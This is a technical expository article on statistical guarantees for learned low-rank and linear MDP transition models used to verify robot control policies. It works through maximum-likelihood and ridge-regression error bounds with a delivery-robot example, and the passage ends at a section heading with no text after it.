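# How Far Learned Low-Rank and Linear Transition Models Can Be Trusted Beyond Their Data

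## Transition models, policies and the data they are learned from

A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, for each state of a system and each action available there. Engineers use such models for robots, traffic and patients under treatment. When they cannot derive a model from physics, they fit one to recordings of the system. They can then test a new way of choosing actions on the fitted model without putting a robot or patient at risk.

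The recordings reflect only how somebody was already running the system. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a package-delivery robot that trains in the main corridor of a warehouse and then chooses a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there and the robot has never seen them. The average error of such a model can be tiny, because nearly all the data come from the corridor, even though the model is wrong about the shortcut the robot has chosen.

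Researchers already use learned models to evaluate robot controllers. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) fine-tuned a video-generating model on robot recordings, ran eight versions of a controller inside it, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. In scenes like those in the training data, the model ranked the controllers accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. A ranking is enough to choose the best of eight controllers, but it doesn't help much in checking a requirement such as "fewer than one collision in a thousand runs", which depends on the actual rate.

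A verifier is a person or program that checks a requirement of that sort using the learned model in place of the real system. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), a verification program takes a safety property and a trained controller and produces a counterexample, a guarantee or a list of unsafe regions. If the program works on a learned model, its result is true of that model, but whether it is also true of the robot depends on how closely the two match, and where.

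### Policies, values and occupancies

The standard mathematical model of such a system is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states s, actions a, a distribution over starting states, a transition law P(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of moving to state s' after action a in state s, and a numerical reward r(s,a) received at each step. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that chooses an action in each state, possibly at random.

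The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average. Some authors add up the rewards over a fixed number of steps H. Others let the process run forever and multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1:

V(π, P) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

A policy π has one value, V(π, P), under the true law P and another, V(π, P̂), under the fitted law P̂. A verifier can compute V(π, P̂), but the goal is to determine V(π, P).

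The occupancy of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state-action pair of the real system. With discounting, as Uehara, Zhang and Sun (2021), in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*, define it, early steps count for more:

d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) · Σₜ γ^t · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

A policy's value is its occupancy times the reward, summed over all state-action pairs and divided by 1−γ. Two policies can therefore differ in value only if their occupancies differ. The occupancy depends on the true law P, so a verifier who doesn't know P doesn't know exactly where the policy will go.

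### The probability of an accident is a value

Most theorems about learned models concern value, but a verifier usually cares about the probability that something bad happens. This probability can be written as a value. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) replace the unsafe states with two artificial ones. A robot that has an accident enters the first for one step, then moves to the second and stays there. If the reward is 1 in the first artificial state and 0 everywhere else, a run collects 1 if it has an accident and 0 otherwise, so the expected total reward is the probability of an accident. Any bound on the error in a value therefore also bounds the error in this probability. Researchers in formal verification define value as a probability directly. For example, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*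 (2024) defines the value of a state as the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the target set from it.

A run that leaves the safe set must count as one accident, however long it stays outside. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limiting expected cumulative cost is not the same as limiting the probability of leaving the safe set. Suppose one policy enters a forbidden loading bay in 1% of runs and stays there for fifty steps, while another enters in 10% of runs and leaves after one step. The expected number of forbidden steps is 0.5 for the first policy and 0.1 for the second. The first policy's expected count is five times higher, although the second policy is ten times more likely to break the rule. The expected count is never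 smaller than the probability, so a low count guarantees a low probability, but a limit on the count can also reject a policy that rarely leaves the safe set.

Without discounting, the value over a fixed number of steps equals the probability of an accident. With a discount factor γ, an accident at step t counts as γ^t, which is about 0.37 for γ = 0.99 and t = 100. For this γ, the discounted value is the probability of an accident in a run that has a 1% chance of ending after every step. If the discounted value is at most 0.01, a verifier can conclude that the probability of an accident by step 100 is at most 0.01/0.37, or about 0.027.

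### Low-rank models and hidden modes

A system with a million states and ten actions has ten million state-action pairs, and a full table of its transition probabilities would need a million entries for each pair. No dataset fills such a table, so a learned model has to assume that the pairs are related in a way that makes a transition recorded in one state evidence about others.

In a low-rank model, d features do the tying:

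P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s') = φ₁(s,a)μ₁(s') + … + φ_d(s,a)μ_d(s')

The vector φ(s,a) describes the present state and action, and μ(s') describes the next state. The model is called low-rank because a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each next state has rank at most d if its entries factor this way. Authors also fix the scale, typically by requiring that φ(s,a) has length at most 1.

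The factorisation is useful because it makes the expected value of any function V of the next state linear in φ. For instance, V could be the probability of an accident from the next state onwards. Its expected value is φ(s,a)·θ, where θ is the sum of μ(s')V(s') over all next states. The d numbers in θ are the same for every state and action. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this to show that, if the reward is also linear in φ, the value of taking an action and then following any policy is linear in φ.

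They assume that φ is known. Most authors call this case a linear MDP and keep "low-rank" for the case where φ has to be learned along with μ. Jiang and Xie (2025) use the terms this way in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, and *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) still defines a linear MDP by a known feature map and an unknown next-state part. Knowing φ leaves d unknown numbers in μ for every state, but it helps a great deal because it determines which states resemble each other.

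The formula is easier to interpret in the models that *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) describes, where φ(s,a) is a list of probabilities over hidden modes. The system draws a mode i with probability φᵢ(s,a), then draws the next state from that mode's distribution μᵢ. If φ(s,a) is one-hot, meaning that one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, the state and action determine the mode.

Not every low-rank model can be read this way with only d modes, because the general definition allows negative features, which cannot be probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some models whose number of features grows only as n² need a number of hidden modes that grows exponentially in n. Hidden modes are still a useful way to think about low-rank models, and they describe some systems exactly, but a theorem proved for hidden modes may not hold for low-rank models in general.

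The accident construction fits this framework. Adding the two artificial states requires only one more feature, to indicate that the run is over, and a second if the reward must also be linear in the features.

### Candidate models and the fixed dataset

Fitting a model means choosing it from a set of candidates, such as all the models that a given neural network architecture can express. Realizability is the assumption that the true transition law is one of these candidates. Nearly every guarantee for learned models depends on this assumption, which can easily fail without anyone noticing. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns against applying theorems about linear MDPs to whatever features a deep network produces, because the true law need not be linear in those features and the theorems can then give misleading confidence.

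Low rank guarantees that good features exist, but finding them from less data than one visit per state requires a limited set of candidates. Agarwal and colleagues show this with an example that has M states and two actions in each. One action leads to a good outcome and the other to a bad one, and a separate coin toss for each state has decided which is which. The rank is only 2, because the features need only record whether the action is the good one. Yet a learner without those features has no information about a state it has not tried. For any algorithm that sees at most M/2 runs, there is a system of this type on which, with probability at least 1/8, the algorithm's policy falls at least 1/8 short of the best possible value.

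The theory mostly measures how far a fitted law is from the true one by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Two forecasts that put the chance of rain at 30% and 40% are 0.1 apart. Some papers, including work by Uehara and colleagues, use the sum of absolute differences instead, which is twice as large, so constants from different papers may need converting. Total variation distance suits safety questions because if two next-state distributions are ε apart, the expected value of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs by at most ε between them, and the probability of a later accident is such a quantity.

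The data are a fixed list of n transitions (s, a, s'). Each pair (s, a) is drawn from the data distribution ρ, and s' is then drawn from the true law. Usually ρ is the occupancy of a behaviour policy, the policy that was running when the data were recorded. Theorists tend to treat the transitions as independent draws, which Jiang and Xie call a simplification because successive steps of one run depend on each other. The list doesn't have to include rewards, because the verifier's requirement defines what counts as an accident. *RENEW* (2026), which also uses transitions without rewards, notes that robotics, driving and healthcare have plenty of recordings but few with reward labels.

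### One policy's data, another policy's verdict

A verifier must use a model fitted to transitions from the behaviour policy to decide whether to approve a different policy, the target policy. The verifier needs to know what the model's accuracy on the behaviour policy's data implies about its evaluation of the target policy.

Reweighting the recorded runs to favour those that look like the target policy's requires no model, but Jiang and Xie explain why it fails over many steps. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the target policy always takes the first, only about one recorded run in a million follows the target policy for twenty steps. A transition model avoids this problem because it can combine steps from different runs, but the verifier then has to trust the model at every state-action pair the target policy visits, including those the behaviour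 policy seldom or never tried.

The problem can be worse when the target policy was found by optimising inside the same learned model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Such a policy may look good partly because the model overestimates how well it performs.

Suppose a delivery robot has 10,000 recorded transitions. At each step it chooses which stretch of floor to cross next, so its policy determines how much time it spends on each surface. The three pure surfaces are dry floor, wet floor and ice. Each has a one-hot feature vector and includes many states, which differ in the robot's position, angle and load. There is also a patch that is half dry and half wet.

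| Surface | Features φ | Recorded transitions | Share of the data | Share of the target policy's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | (1, 0, 0) | 9,000 | 90% | 50% |
| Wet | (0, 1, 0) | 990 | 9.9% | 40% |
| Ice | (0, 0, 1) | 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Half-dry, half-wet patch | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The hidden-mode interpretation holds exactly in this example. On ice, the next state always comes from the ice distribution, whichever icy state the robot is in. On the patch, it comes from the dry distribution half the time and the wet distribution the other half. Three features are too few for a real robot, whose next position depends on its previous one, but they keep the arithmetic short. A verifier who knows the feature vectors just has to estimate a linear model, but one who has only the raw recordings must also learn the vectors, without any data from the patch.

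## What maximum likelihood guarantees: small average error on the data

A verifier who has only raw recordings must choose the features φ and the next-state part μ together. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the candidates that make the recorded transitions most probable. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues use, there is a set Φ of candidates for φ and a set Υ of candidates for μ, and the fit is

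(φ̂, μ̂) = argmax over φ in Φ and μ in Υ of Σᵢ log( φ(sᵢ,aᵢ)·μ(s'ᵢ) )

where the sum runs over the n recorded transitions. The fitted law is then P̂(s'|s,a) = φ̂(s,a)·μ̂(s'). When the features are known and one-hot, as on the robot's three pure surfaces, this can be as simple as counting. The fitted law for ice gives each next state the fraction of the ten ice transitions that ended there.

Uehara and colleagues explicitly assume that, for every state and action, the next-state probabilities defined by each candidate pair add up to 1. Without this requirement, a candidate could achieve an arbitrarily high likelihood by assigning a huge number to every next state.

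Many pairs of φ and μ define the same law, because multiplying φ by an invertible matrix and μ by the transpose of its inverse leaves every probability unchanged. Maximum likelihood therefore estimates the law but doesn't determine the features. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the features may be inaccurate even when the model is accurate.

### The guarantee

Suppose that the true law P is one of N candidates. If Φ and Υ have a thousand members each, N is a million. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the data,

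average over ρ of TV( P̂(·|s,a), P(·|s,a) )² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

where TV is total variation distance and the logarithm is natural. They need this for an algorithm that collects its own data, but the bound applies just as well to a fixed dataset.

For the delivery robot, with a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, log(N/δ) is 16.8 and the bound is 0.0034. The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so a trillion candidates would raise it to just 0.0061. But in the earlier example with a separate coin toss for each of M states, there are 2^M candidates, so the logarithm grows in proportion to M, and the bound stays above 1 until n exceeds about 1.4 times M.

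### Why the proof goes through Hellinger distance

The textbook way to show that a fitted model will hold up on new data is uniform convergence, which means showing that average loss on the data is close to expected loss for all candidate models at once. The candidate with the lowest average loss then has nearly the lowest expected loss. The standard tools for this require losses within a fixed range, but the loss here, −log P̂(s'|s,a), has no upper limit.

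Suppose a candidate matches the true law except that it assigns zero probability to a skid that happens once in 100,000 steps. There is about a 90% chance that 10,000 transitions include no such skid, in which case the candidate's score looks perfect. But its expected loss is infinite, and so is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth, the expected value of log(P/P̂). No finite bound on KL divergence can hold for this candidate, even though its total variation distance from the truth is only 0.00001.

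The proof therefore measures error with a distance that cannot blow up. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q is

H²(p,q) = Σ ( √p(s') − √q(s') )²

summed over next states. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions that never produce the same outcome. A verifier cannot minimise it directly, because that would require the true law. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the simplest way to make it small is to work with the log loss, which requires only the recorded next states.

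Suppose the transitions are independent, and let h be the squared Hellinger distance between a wrong candidate Q and P, averaged over ρ. For one transition, the expected value of √(Q/P) is 1 − h/2, so the expected product of these square roots over n transitions is (1 − h/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nh/2). If Q fits the data at least as well as P, the product is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most e^(−nh/2).

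With h = 0.0034 and n = 10,000, this probability is about 5 in 100 million, which adds up to 5% over a million candidates. So with probability 95%, every candidate at least that far from the true law fits the data worse than the true law does. The true law is itself a candidate, so the best-fitting candidate fits at least as well and must be closer than 0.0034. The bound follows because the squared total variation distance is never larger than the squared Hellinger distance.

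*Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) uses the same process of elimination in a different problem and takes the key inequality from a 1995 theorem by Wong and Shen. The version by Agarwal and colleagues also covers data in which each state-action pair depends on earlier transitions, as when a robot records one long run. The average is then over the states the robot passed through instead of over ρ.

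The constant 2 is correct if total variation distance runs from 0 to 1. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives the same constant for independent draws, with the Hellinger distance on the left-hand side. To convert this to total variation, Agarwal and colleagues use the inequality TV² ≤ H²(1 − H²/4). For two distributions with no outcome in common, H² is 2 and the right-hand side is 1, the maximum of TV² on this scale. On the doubled scale that Uehara and colleagues use, the constant becomes 8, and the robot's bound becomes 0.013 on a quantity that can reach 4.

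Agarwal and colleagues sketch a method that avoids logarithms. It picks the candidate whose predictions best match the data on a collection of test functions with values between −1 and 1. Uniform convergence works for these functions because they are bounded. The resulting guarantee is similar if the collection is rich enough to separate any two candidates.

### Infinitely many candidates

A million candidates is very few. Specifying one takes about 20 bits, less than a single 32-bit parameter of a neural network. A network with a million such parameters has up to 2^32,000,000 settings, and the theorem's bound would fall below 1 only with more than 44 million transitions. If the parameters are real numbers, the number of candidates is infinite and the bound is useless.

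Counting settings is wasteful, though, because many of them produce almost the same law, so statisticians use a bracketing number instead. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) defines a bracket [l, u] as the set of functions that lie everywhere between a lower function l and an upper function u. It is an ε-bracket if l and u are within ε of each other. The bracketing number is the smallest number of ε-brackets that together contain every candidate.

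A bracket's upper function gives every transition at least as much probability as any candidate inside the bracket does. If the upper function fits the data worse than the true model, so does every candidate in the bracket, so the proof can eliminate candidates by checking only the upper functions. Grouping candidates by closeness alone would not allow this, because probabilities of 0 and 0.001 are close but their logarithms are infinitely far apart. An upper function may add up to slightly more than 1, but Uehara and Sun choose brackets so narrow that the excess multiplies the relevant probability by less than e ≈ 2.7 over the whole dataset. For the maximum likelihood fit, their result bounds the average squared error by 4 log(cB/δ)/n, where B is the bracketing number and c is a constant.

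The size of B depends on how flexible the candidates are. In a linear mixture model, the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known functions of (s, a, s'), and only the d weights are unknown. Uehara and Sun show that log B then grows like d·log n, which takes the place of the log N term for a finite set. For a full table of transition probabilities, at the other extreme, the corresponding term is on the order of the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 10¹³ for a system with a million states and ten actions.

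The brackets are used only in the proof, and the estimator doesn't require constructing them, as *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy* (2021) points out. *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) adapts the bracketing argument to data that arrive one after another, and *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adapts it to fixed datasets from a behaviour policy.

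A more practical gap is that nobody can be sure of finding the maximum when the candidates are neural networks. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) allows for this by letting the fitted model's total log-likelihood fall short of the maximum by a tolerance β. In the short argument above, this adds β/n to the bound. If the robot's fit falls short by 10, the bound rises modestly, from 0.0034 to 0.0044. But an engineer who has trained a network usually doesn't know β.

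### What the average allows on each surface

The bound of 0.0034 covers an average over all the data, and most of the data come from dry floor. Write e² for the average squared error on a surface. The theorem then guarantees

0.9·e²(dry) + 0.099·e²(wet) + 0.001·e²(ice) ≤ 0.0034

if the recorded shares are those of ρ. No term on the left can be negative, so each one is at most 0.0034, and dividing by a surface's share gives a bound for that surface alone. The square root of e² is the root-mean-square error.

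| Surface | Share of the data | Bound on average squared error | Bound on root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.0037 | 0.06 |
| Wet | 9.9% | 0.034 | 0.18 |
| Ice | 0.1% | 3.4 | None, since the maximum is 1 |
| Half-dry, half-wet patch | 0% | None | None |

The fitted law could be as wrong as possible in every state on ice and still add only 0.001 to the average error, less than a third of the theorem's bound.

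The theorem bounds the mean squared error on a surface by 33.6 divided by the number of transitions from that surface. A surface needs about 34 transitions before the theorem guarantees anything, and about 3,400 for a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1. With ice at 0.1% of the data, collecting 3,400 transitions from ice would take 3.4 million in total.

These figures are limits on what the theorem can guarantee, and the actual fit may be much better. But ten transitions are very few. If the robot has a 10% chance of sliding into a shelf at each step on ice, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten transitions includes a collision. Estimating probabilities by counting would then give a collision a probability of zero.

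A small average error also allows large errors on parts of the dry floor. The total variation distance can exceed one half on up to 1.3% of the data distribution without violating the bound. Those could be the places next to a loading bay, where an error matters most. Tan and Xu rule out such poorly covered places by assuming that, from every state and after every action, there is a fixed minimum chance that the next state comes from one common distribution. The robot reaches ice about once in a thousand steps, so for ice the assumption could hold only if that minimum chance were very small.

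For rare outcomes in common places, the Hellinger form of the guarantee gives a tighter bound than the total variation form. Suppose the fitted law gives a collision on dry floor zero probability. The total variation bound allows a true probability of about 6% per step, averaged over the dry-floor data. But if one distribution gives an event probability p and another gives it zero, the squared Hellinger distance between them is at least p. The proof bounds that distance by 0.0037 on dry floor, so the true probability is at most 0.37% on average.

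That is sixteen times better, but still far from a requirement such as "fewer than one collision in a thousand runs". At 0.37% per step, about three in ten runs of a hundred steps would include a collision. To guarantee at most one such run in a thousand, the robot would need more than three million transitions on dry floor alone, even if the fitted law predicted no collisions.

### When no candidate is right

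The proof uses realizability only once, to show that the maximum likelihood estimate fits the data at least as well as the true law. If the true law isn't a candidate, the estimate is only guaranteed to fit at least as well as the other candidates, and the elimination argument no longer shows that it is close to the true law.

As the data grow, maximum likelihood then tends towards the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over ρ. The remaining error doesn't shrink with more data, and the weighting by ρ determines where it is largest. Suppose every candidate gives wet floor and ice the same chance of a skid, when the true chances are 2% per step on wet floor and 50% on ice. If the data contain 990 wet transitions and 10 icy ones, the fitted chance is about 2.5% for both. That is close to the true chance on wet floor but only a twentieth of it on ice, and ten million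 transitions in the same proportions would give the same estimate. Suppose the target policy spends 40% of its steps on wet floor, 10% on ice and the rest on dry floor, where it never skids. It will skid on 5.8% of its steps, but the model predicts 1.2%.

Maximum likelihood can choose a bad fit even when one of the candidates is almost exactly right. Suppose there are only two candidates. The first is exact, except that it gives probability zero to a wheel jam that happens once in 10,000 steps. The second allows for the jam but is 0.2 away from the truth in total variation everywhere. There is a 63% chance that 10,000 transitions include at least one jam. If they do, the first candidate has a likelihood of zero, so maximum likelihood chooses the second, even though the first is within 0.0001 of the truth and the second is 2,000 times further away.

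Theorems for approximate candidates need conditions that exclude such cases. *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026) covers sets of candidates that come close to the truth in Hellinger distance, but adds a condition under which Hellinger distance and KL divergence are equivalent. The wheel jam violates this condition, because the first candidate has a tiny Hellinger distance and an infinite KL divergence. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits models of expert behaviour by maximum likelihood, and its general guarantee has an extra term when the model is misspecified. A verifier who doesn't know the true law can't calculate its distance from the nearest candidate, so even a correct theorem of this sort doesn't give a number to put in a safety case.

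### Why held-out data do not settle it

The usual check on a fitted model is to calculate the likelihood it assigns to recordings held out from fitting. This is a good way to catch overfitting and to compare models on common situations. It doesn't measure how far a model is from the truth, because the average held-out loss is the KL divergence plus the system's own randomness. A perfect model of an unpredictable floor can therefore score as poorly as a bad model of a predictable one.

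Errors on rare states barely change the average loss. In the example with the single slippery surface, the model is wrong about ice by a factor of twenty, but this raises the average held-out loss by only about 0.0012. Suppose the verifier sets aside 2,000 transitions and the loss per transition has a standard deviation of 1. The average then has a standard error of 0.022, almost twenty times the increase. Measuring the loss on ice separately would be more sensible, but only about two of the 2,000 transitions would come from ice. With exactly two, there is a one in four chance that neither is a skid.

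More held-out data from ρ would not help with the half-dry, half-wet patch. Two models that differ only on the patch have the same likelihood on any such data, even if one predicts that the robot crosses the patch safely and the other predicts that it crashes every time. Any conclusion about the patch has to come from an assumption about how it resembles the surfaces in the data.

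## Error bounds at a single state: possible with known features, not with learned ones

A linear model with known features makes such an assumption explicit. The verifier knows φ(s,a) for every state and action, including those on the patch, so it only has to estimate the next-state part μ from the data. The expected value of any function V of the next state is φ(s,a)·θ, so the verifier can estimate the d numbers in θ by linear regression.

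### The ridge estimate

Ridge regression picks the θ̂ that minimises

Σᵢ ( V(s'ᵢ) − φ(sᵢ,aᵢ)·θ )² + λ|θ|²

The penalty λ|θ|² guarantees a unique answer even if the data miss some direction in feature space. The solution is

θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φ(sᵢ,aᵢ) V(s'ᵢ), where Λ = Σᵢ φ(sᵢ,aᵢ)φ(sᵢ,aᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The d × d matrix Λ is the sum of the outer products of the recorded feature vectors, plus the ridge term λI. For the delivery robot, its diagonal entries are 9,000 + λ, 990 + λ and 10 + λ, and all other entries are zero.

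Multiplying out φ(s,a)·θ̂ gives a weighted sum of the recorded outcomes, Σᵢ wᵢV(s'ᵢ), with weights wᵢ = φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(sᵢ,aᵢ) that don't depend on V. Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, use this to show that the regression is equivalent to fitting a transition model that puts weight wᵢ on the i-th recorded next state. For the patch, if λ is negligible, this model spreads half the weight evenly over the 9,000 next states recorded on dry floor and half over the 990 recorded on wet floor.

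Duan and Wang note that this model is not necessarily a true transition law. Its weights may not add up to 1. With λ = 1, the weights for ice add up to only 10/11. If two of the ten icy transitions ended in a collision, the estimate is 18% instead of 20%, so the ridge term makes ice look slightly safer than it was in the recordings. Weights can also be negative. Suppose the data came from dry floor and the patch but not from wet floor. The feature vector for wet floor is twice the patch's minus dry floor's, so the regression doubles the patch's collision rate and subtracts dry floor's. If the recorded rates were 1% on the patch and 3% on dry floor, the estimate for wet floor would be −1%.

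### The width of the estimate

Each recorded outcome V(s'ᵢ) differs from its expected value by a random amount. Suppose these differences are independent, with a standard deviation of at most σ. The random part of the prediction's error is their sum weighted by wᵢ, so its standard deviation is at most σ·√(Σwᵢ²), which is never more than

σ·√( φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a) )

The second factor is the width of the estimate at (s,a), often called elliptical because the feature vectors with a given width form an ellipsoid. The width depends only on the features, so a verifier can compute it for any state and action, including those not in the data.

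The width gives a guarantee once it is multiplied by a large enough factor β. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove that, with probability at least 1−ξ, the estimated expectation of the value function is within

β·√( φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a) ), with β = c·dH·√log(2dHK/ξ)

of the true one at every state, action and step. Here K is the number of recorded runs, H is the number of steps in each, c is a constant and λ is 1. They let the transition law change from step to step, so each step has its own Λ. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), subtracts this amount from its estimates. Algorithms that explore add it instead, as a bonus for trying what they know little about, and the survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it in that role.

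Jin and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on linear function approximation, interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of transitions observed in the direction of φ. For the robot, without the ridge term, the numbers are:

| Surface | Recorded transitions | Effective number | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0.011 |
| Wet | 990 | 990 | 0.032 |
| Ice | 10 | 10 | 0.316 |
| Half-dry, half-wet patch | 0 | 3,568 | 0.017 |

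The width for the patch is √(0.25/9,000 + 0.25/990). The estimate for the patch is more precise than the one for wet floor, even though the robot has never recorded a transition on the patch. This is because half of the prediction comes from dry floor, which the data cover very well, and only half of the error on wet floor carries over.

This works because the patch shares its features with surfaces in the data. Jin, Yang and Wang show that in a model with a separate feature for every state-action pair, the width is 1/√(N+λ), where N is the number of times the pair appears in the data. With λ = 1, a pair that never appears has a width of 1, the largest possible.

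Extrapolating gives a wider error bound than interpolating. If the data consisted of 9,000 transitions from dry floor and 1,000 from the patch, the width for wet floor would be √(4/1,000 + 1/9,000), or 0.064, about twice what 1,000 transitions from wet floor itself would give.

### How large β is

The error can exceed a width of 0.017, because the error bound is the width multiplied by a factor β. For one event that the verifier chooses before looking at the data, such as a collision at the next step, the concentration inequality that Jin, Yang and Wang use gives a β of about 7.5 at 95% confidence. The error in the collision probability is then at most 0.08 on dry floor, 0.24 on wet floor and 0.13 on the patch. For ice the bound exceeds 1.

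These bounds are loose because the inequality must hold for any collection of feature vectors. The robot's recorded vectors are all one-hot, so the verifier can count collisions on each surface and apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages. At the same confidence, the errors are at most 0.016 on dry floor, 0.049 on wet floor and 0.49 on ice. The collision probability on the patch is the average of the probabilities on dry and wet floor, so its error is at most 0.033.

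Predictions over many steps need a larger β. The value function for one step is itself estimated from later steps of the same runs, so the bound has to hold for every function the procedure might produce. This raises β from order √d·H to order d·H. Jin, Yang and Wang bring it back to √d·H by using a separate group of runs for each step, but each group then has only K/H runs.

The constant c also matters, and the proof needs it to be about 22. With d = 3, H = 100, 95% confidence and 10,000 runs, there are 10,000 transitions for each step. An accident probability is at most 1, while a general value can reach H, so β can be divided by H, but it is still about 285. Multiplying it by the width for dry floor gives an error bound of 3 on a probability. The theorem is informative about how fast the error shrinks with more data, but a verifier who needs a number for a safety case will need a sharper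 constant.

### What the bound covers

The bound holds at every state-action pair at once. A bound that held at each pair separately with probability 95% would be much weaker, because it could fail at 50,000 out of a million pairs, and optimising a policy inside the model could steer the policy towards those pairs. With a simultaneous bound, the verifier doesn't need to know in advance which pairs the policy will visit.

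One β is enough for every pair because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The error at (s,a) is φ(s,a)·(θ̂−θ), and

|φ(s,a)·(θ̂−θ)| ≤ √( φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a) ) · √( (θ̂−θ)ᵀΛ(θ̂−θ) )

The first factor is the width. The second is the same for all states and actions, and its square is the sum of squared prediction errors at the recorded pairs plus λ|θ̂−θ|². Once the verifier has a bound on the second factor, multiplying it by the width at any pair bounds the prediction error there.

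Jin, Yang and Wang assume nothing about how well the data cover the system. Whoever records the data can choose the actions, even adversarially, as long as each next state comes from the true law. Where coverage is poor, the width is large, and the verifier can see this. The maximum likelihood bound is an average over ρ, so the verifier can't use it to detect poor coverage at an individual state.

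However, the linear bound covers only the expected values of certain functions, whereas maximum likelihood bounds the total variation distance. Jin and colleagues point out that a linear model still has infinitely many degrees of freedom, because μ is unknown. If the robot's position is continuous, the estimated law puts all its weight on the exact positions in the data, and the true law gives those positions probability zero. The total variation distance is therefore 1, however many transitions the robot records. The estimate of the robot's chance of ending up within a metre of a shelf can still be very accurate. A verifier can use the bound for an event specified in advance, or for the value functions that the procedure computes, but not for an event chosen to fit the recordings.

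The bound also holds only if the law is linear in φ at the state in question. If water and dust on the patch formed a slippery paste, the robot could crash there every time, even if it was safe on both dry and wet floor. The width would still be 0.017, and no recording from the pure surfaces would reveal the problem.

Jin and colleagues allow the transition law to be only approximately linear, within total variation distance ζ of a linear law at every state and action. They add a term to β proportional to ζ and to the square root of the amount of data. The width shrinks in inverse proportion to that square root, so more data does not remove this part of the error. The verifier also has to know ζ, including its size on the patch.

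### Why the argument fails when the features are learned

In a low-rank model the verifier has only a set of candidates for φ, as in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026). The error in the expected value of V is now

φ̂(s,a)·θ̂ − φ(s,a)·θ

where φ̂ is the fitted feature map and θ̂ is the sum of μ̂(s')V(s') over next states. With known features, both terms contain the same φ(s,a), which the Cauchy–Schwarz argument separates from the rest. Uehara and colleagues explain that this is impossible here because the fitted and true models don't share a representation.

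Joining the two feature vectors into a single vector of length 2d solves this in theory, because the error is linear in that longer vector and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applies again. But the resulting width depends on the true φ, so the verifier can't compute it.

Suppose three candidate feature maps, paired with the same μ, differ only on the patch. One represents it as half dry and half wet, another as dry, and the third as ice. Maximum likelihood could return any of them.

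Suppose the robot collides on 0.1% of its steps on dry floor and 5% on wet floor, so the true rate on the patch is 2.55%. If the fit treats the patch as dry, it predicts 0.1%, about 25 times too low. The width computed from these learned features is 0.011, the smallest in the table, so the verifier would assign its highest confidence to a place that the robot has never visited and the model has misclassified. If the fit treats the patch as ice, the width is 0.316. Neither width measures how much can be learned about the patch from the data, because both are computed as if the features were known, when the features are what is uncertain.

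A state with one or two recordings is not much safer, since giving it the wrong features barely changes the total likelihood.

Splitting the data solves only part of the problem. Learning the features from one half, freezing them, and running ridge regression on the other half as if they were known keeps the features from being fitted to the same random outcomes as the regression. But the true law may not be linear in the frozen features, and the regression then has an approximation error ζ of unknown size. In the example where the fit treats the patch as dry, ζ is the whole difference between the patch and dry floor.

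Pointwise bounds exist for some nonlinear models. Theorists describe these models using the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how long a model can keep making surprising errors at new points after fitting all the earlier ones. Uehara and colleagues write that the only examples they know with a low eluder dimension are linear models and, under strong assumptions, generalised linear models, which leaves out neural networks that learn their own features.

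### Accurate models with inaccurate features

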